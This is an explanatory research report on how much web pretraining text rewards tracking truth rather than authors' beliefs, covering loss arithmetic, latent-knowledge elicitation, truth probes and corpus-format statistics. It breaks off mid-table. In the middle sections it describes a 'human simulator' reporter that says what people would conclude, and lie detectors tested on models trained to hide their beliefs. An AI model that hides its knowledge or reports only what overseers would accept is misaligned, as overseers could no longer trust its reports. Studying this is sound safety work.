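# How much web-scale training text depends on whether its claims are true

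## Next-token prediction and where the question comes from

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the model divides its probability among about that many candidates at every step. The model learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts each token of an enormous body of existing text from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers then use other kinds of training to turn the model into a chatbot.

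Much of the text in a pretraining corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes as a nonprofit that regularly collects and stores billions of web pages. Corpora now contain trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 32 trillion, and Olmo 3, a smaller model released with its training data, on 5.9 trillion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 4.51 trillion of its tokens, or 76.1%, came from Common Crawl. Some developers now use much less web text. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it makes up 70% of the first and longest stage of pretraining but only 26% of the second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 23.8 trillion training tokens, of which 40% are web text, 35% code and 24% science and engineering material. Most developers publish at most totals of this kind and keep the detailed composition private,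 so anyone who wants to count things in training text has to work mainly with the open corpora.

The score for a prediction is its loss, which in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a web page begins a sentence with "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives Canberra a probability of 1/2 and Sydney 1/16 (treating each name as one token). If the next word is Canberra, the loss is 1 bit. If the writer wrongly thought the capital was Sydney and wrote that, the loss is 4 bits. A second model that gave Canberra nearly all the probability and Sydney only 1/1,024 would have a lower loss if the page said Canberra, but a loss of 10 bits if it said Sydney. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word the writer used, whether or not that word is correct.

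These are the same bits as in computer storage. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the loss on a token is the number of bits needed to encode it using a code based on the model's probabilities. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) extends this to training as a whole, where lowering the loss means finding a shorter lossless encoding of the text. The value of a piece of information can therefore be measured by the bits it saves. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia saves bits on every page whose author also knows it, and knowing that a particular author thinks it is Sydney saves bits on that author's page.

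### Reporting what a model knows, or simulating a person

Researchers study the difference between those two kinds of knowledge because they worry about oversight. If AI systems come to know things that people cannot check, people will want the systems' answers to be true, not just convincing. In this literature, a model "knows" something when the information is present in its internal computation and affects its predictions, whether or not the model has a mind.

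*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its standard form, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions, and another part picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. A predictor that gets the video right in such a case must represent the tampering in some form, because the tampering produces the picture. This information is called latent knowledge because the model contains it but doesn't output it.

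The obvious way to extract this information is to add a second output, which the paper calls the reporter. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers, and hope it still answers correctly in cases they cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues object that two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports the place. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. In the simple cases people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical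 answers and have identical loss. They differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that all is well.

If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, since a tie between the two reporters was bad enough for their purposes. The problem matters more for web text than it did for the vault, and it can't be set aside in pretraining, because the "labels" there are whatever people wrote, including their errors.

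### Looking for truth without labels

One response is to do without human answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researcher writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then runs both versions through the model and records the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to a prediction. The researcher then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", to try to remove the effect of the answer word itself.

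The researcher then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call this probability p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. The fit makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, which is also true of a useless probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5. The second term penalizes that probe, because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero when the probe gives one of the two versions a zero probability of being true. The formula uses neither the correct answers nor the model's own answers.

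These results are old and come from models much smaller than today's. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the same models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. Something in the model's activations therefore still tracked the right answers when its output became less accurate. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this finding rests mainly on one model.

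The experiment could not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what an informed person would say, because it used questions that people can answer, and on such questions the two have the same labels. The rule about negation does not separate them either. A person who accepts a statement generally rejects its negation, so a probe for human opinion can satisfy the formula just as well as a probe for truth.

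One reason for hope despite this is that a model may hold only a handful of features that behave like truth, such as whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true. If so, a researcher could find them all by repeating the search, each time excluding those already found, and would then need very little extra information to choose among them. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight candidates. A natural way to tell the two main candidates apart is to ask questions that no human can answer. A feature for human opinion should then stay around 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should often give probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

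All this assumes that the second feature exists. It might, because a model that has just processed a series of correct answers to very hard questions will predict the next answer better if it tracks correctness. But a model can predict much human text well by tracking what a human would say, and the models of 2022 quite possibly had only a feature of roughly that kind.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed the assumption that few features would qualify. They proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the formula. For example, the property could be ending in the word "banana". If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever the question has the property, and the reverse whenever it does not, both terms are zero. In practice, when they added "banana" to half of the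 questions and "shed" to the other half, the probe often learned to detect the word. When the prompt described a character's opinion, the probe tended to learn the opinion. The proof seems decisive against consistency as a sufficient test for truth, but only experiments can settle how many truth-like features a real model has.

Newer label-free methods score far better on standard tests. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model choose labels that predict one another and do not conflict. This matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out that the consistency rule used there drew on the correct answers, which may have inflated the score. They also warn that simpler methods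 with similar results may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets and found no reliable method. When the prompt asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were correct, the labels from all but one type of method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

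### From the model to the text

So the methods depend on the model representing truth separately from "what people would say", and it is unclear whether it does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple notion of truth that researchers have found in pretrained models as consistency with the majority of the training examples, which is close to a definition of received opinion. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) offers similar but less clear evidence. It finds that probes for truth are reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and that they fail when the truth of a statement depends on intermediate results that the model has to compute. Facts that a model can recall are generally ones that people have written down many times, which need not be true of the results it computes.

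Probing experiments examine a trained model, but we can also ask what pretraining gives a model reason to learn. Call what a writer takes to be true when writing, rightly or wrongly, the author's belief. On most pages about Canberra the author's belief is true, so a model reduces its loss equally whether it has learned the fact or what people think. Modeling belief helps a model predict mistaken pages, while modeling the facts helps it predict text that the facts shape regardless of what the writer believed. If both kinds of text are extremely rare, using a single feature for what is true and what people say is true would barely raise the loss, and there would be little pressure to split it in two. If they are common, using a single feature would raise the loss substantially.

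Even if only one token in a thousand depended on whether a claim is true, Olmo 3's corpus would still contain 5.9 billion such tokens, and a model might learn a good deal from them.

For what share of the tokens in a web-scale training corpus does the best prediction depend on whether a claim is true, rather than on whether its author believed it?

This question is about the text, so it has an answer before anyone trains a model. In principle, someone could find it by drawing a random sample of the corpus, checking the claims and working out what the writers believed. The answer would not show what a particular model has learned, because models of different sizes can use the same corpus differently. Finding that out takes training experiments with known proportions of true and false text.

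## Three ways a token can relate to the truth

A fact usually gets into a training corpus by way of somebody's head. Something is the case in the world (W), an author forms a belief about it (B), and the author writes a sentence whose next token is X:

W → B → X

The predictor has direct access to none of the three. It has only the context C, which is the text up to that point.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a longer version of this chain. People observe the world and form beliefs, their beliefs and desires produce an intention to communicate, and that intention produces words. A corpus is a large sample of the words, without the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. Desires matter a great deal when people lie or write fiction, but the shorter chain is enough when an author is sincerely stating a fact.

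### How belief screens off the world

In the short chain, the world affects the text only through the author. If you know what the author believes, knowing the facts doesn't help you predict the text. An author who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney", wherever the capital actually is.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. Storms often follow a fall in the mercury, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once you know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer doesn't help you predict a storm. If it is broken and the mercury stays put, a storm is just as likely. Air pressure is a common cause of the mercury's fall and the storm, whereas belief is a link in a chain from the world to the text, but screening off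 happens in chains too. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on when to defer to experts, describes a chain in which the truth of a claim produces good arguments for it and the arguments convince experts. Someone who knows how good the arguments are learns nothing more about the truth from the experts' opinion.

Information theory expresses this in bits. The quantity I(X;W|C) is the average number of bits by which learning W lowers the loss of the best possible prediction of X, for a predictor that already has C. Whatever stands after the vertical bar is already known. For a sincere claim, two things hold at once:

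I(X;W|B,C) = 0, while I(X;W|C) is large.

If a predictor has only the context, adding the facts improves its predictions of what an author will write a lot, because authors are often right. Adding the facts doesn't help if the predictor already has the author's belief as well as the context.

B has to include everything the author believes that bears on the sentence. A lost traveler who thinks he is in Sydney may still describe the Canberra streets in front of him. Facts about Canberra then help to predict his description through his true beliefs about what he sees, even though he is wrong about where he is. These quantities are also averages, so the answer has to be uncertain to begin with. Since the capital of Australia is the same on every page, the average has to run over many questions of the same sort, or over the answers to which a predictor gives some probability before it has learned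 the right one.

Beliefs also have causes other than the truth. *Eliezer, where do your strong claims about the causal structure*, a discussion of the diagram in that essay, adds two more arrows pointing to expert belief, one for noise (unpredictable distortions) and one for bias (distortions in a predictable direction). In a corpus, noise produces scattered errors that differ from author to author, while bias produces shared errors, where many authors repeat the same false claim, as they do with Sydney. A model can learn shared errors, but not scattered ones, just by seeing them often enough.

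### Agreement, disagreement and belief-independent tokens

Most tokens in a factual sentence carry grammar or style. A fact span is the shortest stretch of text that supplies a specific piece of world knowledge, such as a date, name or quantity. On a page about Canberra, the fact span in "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927" is "1927". A fact token is any token in a fact span, even if the stated fact is false. Fact tokens come in three kinds.

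An *agreement token* is a fact token whose author has a true belief about the matter. Knowing the truth and knowing the author's belief lead to the same prediction, so both kinds of knowledge help equally in predicting the token.

At a *disagreement token*, the author's belief is false and the text follows that belief. Training on it rewards a model for knowing what the author thinks, and penalizes the model more the more confident it is in the truth.

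A *belief-independent token* is one that the truth helps to predict even when the author's belief is known, so that I(X;W|B,C) is greater than zero. An example is a temperature that an automatic weather station posts to a web page every ten minutes. No one needs to have a belief about the 4:10 a.m. reading, but the weather at 4:10 helps to predict it.

Only belief-independent tokens depend on the truth rather than on belief. Disagreement tokens belong to a looser version of the question, which asks how often truth and belief lead to different predictions. Both versions matter for what a model learns. A model that uses a single feature for truth and opinion will predict disagreement tokens worse, but it can avoid this by tracking opinions alone. Belief-independent tokens are the only ones a model can predict better by tracking the facts separately from all opinions. The definitions don't determine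 how many tokens of each kind there are, so the tokens have to be counted.

### The capital of Australia in bits

Suppose 100 texts name the capital of Australia, and 90 of them have Canberra and 10 have Sydney. All the authors are sincere, so there are 90 agreement tokens and 10 disagreement tokens (again treating each name as one token). Three predictors do as follows:

| Predictor | Loss on each "Canberra" | Loss on each "Sydney" | Average loss |
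|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the truth 99% and Sydney 1% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Matches the frequencies, 90% and 10% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Knows each author's belief perfectly | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The predictor that is nearly sure of the truth does worst. Compared with the frequency matcher, it saves about 12 bits in total on the 90 correct texts but loses about 33 on the 10 mistaken ones. Training on these texts would push its probabilities towards 90% and 10%, which is how often people say each name. Once the probabilities match those rates, telling the model which name is right would not lower its loss further. Only a predictor that can identify which authors are mistaken could remove the remaining 0.47 bits.

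When people have repeated a claim many times, knowing whether it is true may add nothing, because counting the repetitions works just as well.

The arithmetic is very different for a claim that appears nowhere else in the corpus. Suppose a local historian writes that a certain bridge opened in a certain year, and the fifty years from 1851 to 1900 are all equally plausible. A predictor with no further knowledge has no frequencies to match, so it gives each year 2% and loses log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Now suppose that historians of this sort are right 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other 49 years at random. A model that can work out the true year from other documents, such as the accounts of the company that built the bridge, can give that year 90% and split the rest evenly among the others. Knowing the truth then reduces the average loss by 4.6 bits, to about 1.0 bit.

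Overconfidence matters much less here. If the model assigns 99% probability to the true year, its average loss is about 1.2 bits, which is still 4.4 bits lower than without knowledge of the true year.

These numbers also fit the two formulas. Learning the truth saves 4.6 bits, so I(X;W|C) is 4.6, and learning the historian's belief afterwards saves the last 1.0. Learning the belief first would save all 5.6 bits, and learning the truth would then save nothing, so I(X;W|B,C) is zero. But a predictor rarely has the chance to learn the belief first. The historian has not yet mentioned the year, so the predictor can infer from the context only that his belief about it is probably right.

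### Whether belief is enough

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a language model has no use for the truth. The argument would go:

1. People wrote the text.
2. What people sincerely write depends on the world only through what they believe.
3. A predictor that knew what each author believed would therefore gain nothing from the facts.
4. So pretraining rewards a model for representing beliefs and gives it no reason to represent the truth separately.

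Andreas tested this with an imagined encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict the next statement without telling it who had written what. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and the remaining 36% only with type O. A simple probe of the network's activations at the fifth statement identified the type of author 98% of the time. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average activations for type A articles, in which case 89% of what it generated was type A.

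Nothing in this set-up determines whether A or B is right, so the network could predict the encyclopedia as well as anything can without access to the truth. Andreas draws a similar conclusion about real models. If authors with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any particular statement. It would encode only the beliefs of the authors it is modeling at the moment.

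The argument has two problems. First, step 2 covers only sincere statements of belief, and Andreas himself notes in passing that real corpora contain text from automated processes that have no intentions. Second, step 4 does not follow from step 3, because step 3 is about a predictor that already knows what each author believes.

### Inferring beliefs from the truth

A language model has to infer what an author believes from the context, which often contains no direct evidence about a particular point until the author states it. Since authors are usually right, the natural way to guess the belief is to work out the truth and then adjust for any signs that this author is unreliable. On this view, a good predictor still needs the truth to infer the belief.

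The adjustment can be valuable too. In one of Andreas's examples, a text begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Almost nobody believes this, so knowledge about rutabagas helps little in predicting the rest of the sentence. The model has to infer what else a person with this belief would think.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggested that models do this by sorting authors into groups. Sources that tend to be right may resemble one another in style and in the claims they accept, so a model could learn to recognize them as a group. They tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot, by fitting a probe to its activations while it processed questions that many people get wrong. The probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms)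 of about 65%, better than guessing. Since the model had not yet answered, Joshi and colleagues think the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. This is some evidence that the model infers what kind of writer it is dealing with, though the score is not very high.

The gain from recognizing unreliable authors has an exact value in a simple case. In the model world of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, each training example contains two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A predictor that works out from the first statement which sort of example it has will save, on the second, up to

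H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is one bit when half the examples are correct, 0.47 bits when 90% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The 90% figure equals the gap in the Canberra example between matching the frequencies and knowing each author's belief, because both measure the value of being told whether a particular author is right.

All this depends on errors coming in clusters. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tests for such clusters in news articles, and reports that two events presented as not having happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels mark only whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place, and that the trains therefore did not stop, contains two such events and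 no false claims.

The main objection to this argument, that a model may be able to start from received opinion instead of the truth, fails for claims that nobody has made before. In the model world above, the "correct" answer to a question is the one that appears most often in training, so a model could do everything the theory requires by storing what people usually say and detecting when an author departs from it. For the capital of Australia, received opinion and the truth are the same. But there is no received opinion about the bridge, so a model can get those 4.6 bits only by working out the year.

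The argument's strength therefore depends on how many claims in the corpus are both new and possible to work out from other information. Even at its strongest, it applies only to agreement tokens, where truth is useful because it is the best available guide to belief.

### Text that depends on more than its author knows

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued more broadly against the idea that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He reasoned roughly that training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next token, whatever process produced it, and that some of those processes are much harder to predict than to carry out. He concluded that a predictor may need abilities the author did not, and that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

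One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. A person can write an entry by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them, and writing 8,633, 89, 97. The predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them easily, but there is no known practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that no human could have foreseen.

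He makes a related point about mistakes. A child who adds 27 and 35 and forgets to carry the one will write 52. The child only has to be careless, but predicting that answer requires a model of how children go wrong, and the most direct way to get 52 is to follow the correct procedure for addition and skip the carry.

These examples show that predicting text can be harder than writing it, but they are weaker examples of text that depends on more than its author knows. The scientist knows the results by the time she writes them up, and the reporter knows what happened. Their beliefs still screen off the world, so these are agreement tokens under the definitions above. They are hard to predict because the predictor can't infer what the scientist believes without working out how the experiment went. Yudkowsky's argument mostly supports the claim that a predictor gets at an author's beliefs by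 working out the truth, and his examples are especially demanding cases of this.

Better examples come from text that nobody worked out or checked. Yudkowsky mentions hashes, which are random-looking strings that a program computes from a piece of text. If a page lists texts, each followed by its hash, the characters of the hashes are belief-independent tokens, because the person who posted the page didn't know them before running the program and probably never read them afterwards.

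The prime factors also show a limit of the formulas. The number 8,633 has only one prime factorization, so strictly speaking, the factors add no information to the product, and an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would predict them with no loss. But a real model could save many bits if it were given the factors. For mathematical truths, "knowing the truth" therefore has to include having done the calculation.

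One objection readers raised in the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* was that comparing a model's task with "being an actual human" makes little sense, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and do so imperfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that human tasks are not easier in principle, but replied that he was only rebutting the claim that learning to imitate people cannot produce abilities that people lack. His reply seems right, and the argument still holds in this more modest form.

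Another reader saw no reason to think that real models would ever predict well enough for the extreme cases to matter. This objection has more force here, because no model will predict a long hash by ordinary next-token prediction. The tokens in such hashes add to the total that depends on the truth, but they teach a model nothing about the world. A count of belief-independent tokens is therefore an upper limit on the number that are useful in training.

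### Tracking the truth as a means to an end

The remaining argument concerns what goes on inside the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made it in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* against critics who say a language model cannot have beliefs. The critics reason that because a model only predicts which words follow which, its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

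The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann accept the premise but reject the conclusion. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs beliefs about companies to earn them. Similarly, the ability to tell true sentences from false ones might help a model predict words, so training could produce that ability even though it isn't the training objective. They regard whether this happens as a largely empirical question, because some environments put little pressure on a creature to have accurate beliefs and a few put pressure on it to have none.

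This refutes the critics, because it only has to show that a next-token predictor can track the truth. As an argument that models *do* track it, the comparison with the investor is too generous, because her returns depend on how companies perform, while a language model's loss depends on what people write about them. The model is more like someone who bets on what tomorrow's newspaper will print. That person also needs to know a lot about companies, but when the newspaper is wrong, they win by predicting the error. The pressure towards truth comes, as before, from new claims whose answers a model can work out and from text that depends on the facts whatever its author thinks.

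This has proved difficult to test directly. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes to three layers of LLaMA 30b, a model from early 2023, using true and false statements on several subjects. The last layer's probes were right about 83% of the time on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 41% of the time on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. The probes had evidently found something that correlates with truth in simple sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. One is that the model must use the state in making its predictions, so a probe's success is not enough on its own.

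This year's results are not much more encouraging. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide what they believe. The detectors based on activations or output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The one that worked well relied on the models' written reasoning, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to establish what the models believed.

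### Hard cases

A count of the three kinds needs rules for text that does not fit the simple chain.

If a blogger copies the claim about Sydney from another site and believes it, the chain is longer, but his page still contains a disagreement token like the original. If a program copies the page and nobody reads it, the copier has no belief. The sensible rule is to treat the person who first wrote the sentence as its author, which again gives a disagreement token. One person's mistake can therefore produce thousands of them. Repetition on the same page is different, because once the page has named Sydney as the capital, the model can usually predict the second mention from the first, and knowing the truth or more about the author helps little.

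Pasted program output is the clearest source of belief-independent tokens, but whether a token qualifies depends on what the author has read by the time she posts. Suppose a programmer expects her code to print 12, it prints 13, and she pastes the result into a forum post to ask what went wrong. Her earlier expectation is a bad guide to the token, but she has seen the 13 by the time she posts, so her belief *when writing* predicts it perfectly and it is an agreement token. If she pastes a 400-line log and has looked only at the last line, most of the numbers in it are belief-independent. Someone sampling a corpus can't see which lines the author read, so any count of these tokens will be uncertain.

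A lie does not state what its writer believes. Someone who knows that the capital is Canberra but writes "Sydney" to mislead a reader has a true belief, so "Sydney" is an agreement token by definition. The label fits here because the truth and the liar's belief are equally useful for predicting the lie, though neither helps much. If there were 50 plausible answers and the liar avoided only the true one, knowing the truth would save 0.03 bits. Predicting the lie well would require knowing the liar's purpose. The same applies to a novel set in a world where Sydney is the capital. Because a false statement is not always a disagreement token, the share of false claims in a corpus will overstate the share of mistaken beliefs.

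If an author believes that Canberra is the capital only because the name sounds official, the token is still an agreement token, because her belief is true and the definition does not require good reasons for it. The case is different if she has no belief and happens to pick Canberra at random from 50 cities. Knowing the truth would not have helped to predict her choice, since she was equally likely to pick any of the cities. Yet her sentence looks like any other correct statement. Whether the truth helps to predict a token depends on what authors of that sort would write across many cases, so a classification of single tokens will always include some luck.

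Vague claims raise an earlier problem, because the facts may not determine whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann list several sentences that are hard to label true or false, among them "France is hexagonal" and the claim that Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time. An author's belief still predicts well whether he will write such a sentence, but there is no agreed fact for the belief to match. Most of these sentences supply no specific date, name or quantity, so they contain no fact span and are not counted. Rounded figures are counted and need a tolerance. "About half a million people" describes Canberra's population reasonably well and Sydney's poorly. "About 400,000" for Canberra might be an error, an old figure or generous rounding, and two careful checkers could disagree about which.

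## How much web text states facts at all

A fact span can occur only where a text presents something as true, and much web text doesn't. Recipes give instructions, online shops advertise products, and novels describe invented events. A count of fact tokens therefore has to start with the share of text that makes factual claims, meaning statements that someone could in principle check. "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927" and "I flew to Canberra last Tuesday" are both factual claims, while "Canberra is dull" is an opinion.

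Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of a pretraining corpus states facts. But some researchers have sorted whole corpora by type of page, and others have labelled individual sentences in much smaller samples.

### The formats in a training corpus

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format describes a page's style, purpose and origin. For example, a page about beekeeping might be an encyclopedia article, a tutorial, a product page or an argument in a comment section. Knowing a page's topic helps little in predicting its format. The two scored about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other).

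Wettig and colleagues started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and removed junk and duplicates, which left 200 billion. Labelling all of that with a large language model would have cost too much, so they had one Llama model label a million pages and a much larger one label 100,000. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

The table gives the shares they found. The grouping by what the text mostly does is this report's own judgement, because WebOrganizer's categories were not designed to separate pages that make claims from pages that don't.

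| What the text mostly does | Formats, with their shares of the corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|
| States facts | News articles 9.0%, nonfiction writing 6.6%, knowledge articles 3.6%, organizations' news 3.4%, academic writing 2.7%, organizations' "about" pages 1.7%, personal "about" pages 1.1%, FAQs 0.4% | 28.5% |
| Mixes facts with opinion and talk | Personal blogs 22.9%, comment sections 8.3%, listicles 3.1%, audio transcripts 2.5%, question-and-answer forums 0.8% | 37.6% |
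| Sells, instructs, entertains, reviews or points to other pages | Product pages 11.5%, content listings 7.9%, tutorials 3.6%, spam and ads 2.2%, creative writing 1.9%, user reviews 1.9%, truncated pages 0.9%, customer support 0.8%, legal notices 0.6% | 31.3% |
| Records data or program output | Structured data 2.1%, documentation 0.6% | 2.7% |

Knowledge articles, the format that includes Wikipedia, make up less than 4% of the corpus. Personal blogs make up more than six times that share.

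Several formats could be classified differently. Product pages are the biggest problem, because they are meant to sell but also state facts the seller usually knows, such as a lamp's height, weight and price. Moving them in with the formats that mostly state facts would raise that group from 28.5% to 40.0%. Tutorials are also hard to place, because WebOrganizer puts recipes, which give instructions, in the same category as online courses in subjects like chemistry, which consist largely of factual claims. WebOrganizer counts editorials as nonfiction writing rather than news articles, so the nonfiction category contains a good deal of opinion.

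A neutral tone doesn't show that a text states facts. *ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on identifying genres automatically, defines instructions, legal text and encyclopedia articles as "objective", and allows news to be objective or subjective. But a recipe can be objective in this sense while making almost no factual claims.

### How far to trust the labels

The small classifier agreed with the large Llama model on the format of 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% in the worst category. Those figures cover only the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of its label. They also measure agreement between two models, so they don't show how often a person would choose the same format. The large model was fairly consistent. When Wettig and colleagues shuffled the order of the categories and examples in its instructions, it gave the same answer on 97% of these pages.

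A bigger limitation is that each page gets a single label, so a news article with two hundred reader comments below it has to be labeled as either a news article or a comment section. A page's format also doesn't show whether its claims are true, and Wettig and colleagues list factual errors among the things their categories don't capture.

### A more heavily filtered corpus

The mix depends a lot on who prepared the corpus. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) also started from Common Crawl, but kept pages that a classifier judged similar to questions in standard language model tests. They then sorted these pages with a classifier trained on WebOrganizer's labels.

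| Format | WebOrganizer's corpus | Blu-WERP |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 11.5% |

Nonfiction and knowledge articles together make up 10.2% of WebOrganizer's corpus and 29.7% of Blu-WERP. The comparison is loose because Gowtham and colleagues don't specify whether they counted pages or tokens, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. So no single share of factual text applies to every model trained on web data. Selecting for text that resembles test questions also brings in many more tutorials, which push the share of factual text down. Gowtham and colleagues note that their pipeline does not check whether pages are correct.

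### Data and program output

Structured data is the obvious place to look for belief-independent tokens. It makes up 2.1% of WebOrganizer's corpus, which would come to about 4 billion tokens out of 200 billion.

The category covers tables, datasheets, movie databases, glossaries, dictionaries and data files. Most of these are probably not belief-independent. A person compiled the glossary and presumably believed the definitions, and someone typed the release dates into the movie database. An automatic weather log doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs in this way, but it gets the same label as a glossary.

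But program output and measurements also appear under other labels. Programmers paste error logs into forums, researchers publish tables of results, and documentation includes source code. The 2.1% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on belief-independent text, though it gives a rough idea of the amount.

Corpus builders may also discard such pages before anyone counts them. Blu-WERP filters out pages with too little alphabetic text, which would include a page of bare temperature readings. That filter removed only 0.26% of the tokens in a test batch, which suggests that there were never many number-heavy pages, although earlier filters may already have removed some.

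### What linguists found on the open web

Linguists have sorted web pages for longer than AI developers have. They use the word register for a variety of text tied to a particular situation and purpose, such as a news report or a discussion forum. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies describe the study that produced the Corpus of Online Registers of English. They randomly sampled pages that Google had returned in late 2012 for very common three-word phrases such as "is not the". Their final sample had 48,571 pages from five English-speaking countries.

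When people in earlier studies were asked to name a page's register directly, agreement was below 50% in some cases. Biber and colleagues recruited 908 people online and asked them simpler questions, with four people judging each page. They decided whether the text began as speech or writing, and whether it was a discussion among several people. If it wasn't a discussion, they chose its main purpose: to narrate events, describe information, express an opinion, use facts to persuade, give instructions or express something in lyrics.

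A later project trained a classifier on labels from the same scheme and applied it to HPLT v2, a corpus for language models drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports the result. The table compares this result with the earlier one.

| Register | Open web, 2012 | HPLT v2, English |
|---|---|---|
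| Narrative (mostly news and blogs) | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| Informational description | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Opinion | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| How-to and instructions | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Informational persuasion (mostly selling) | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| More than one register | 29.2% | 23.6% |

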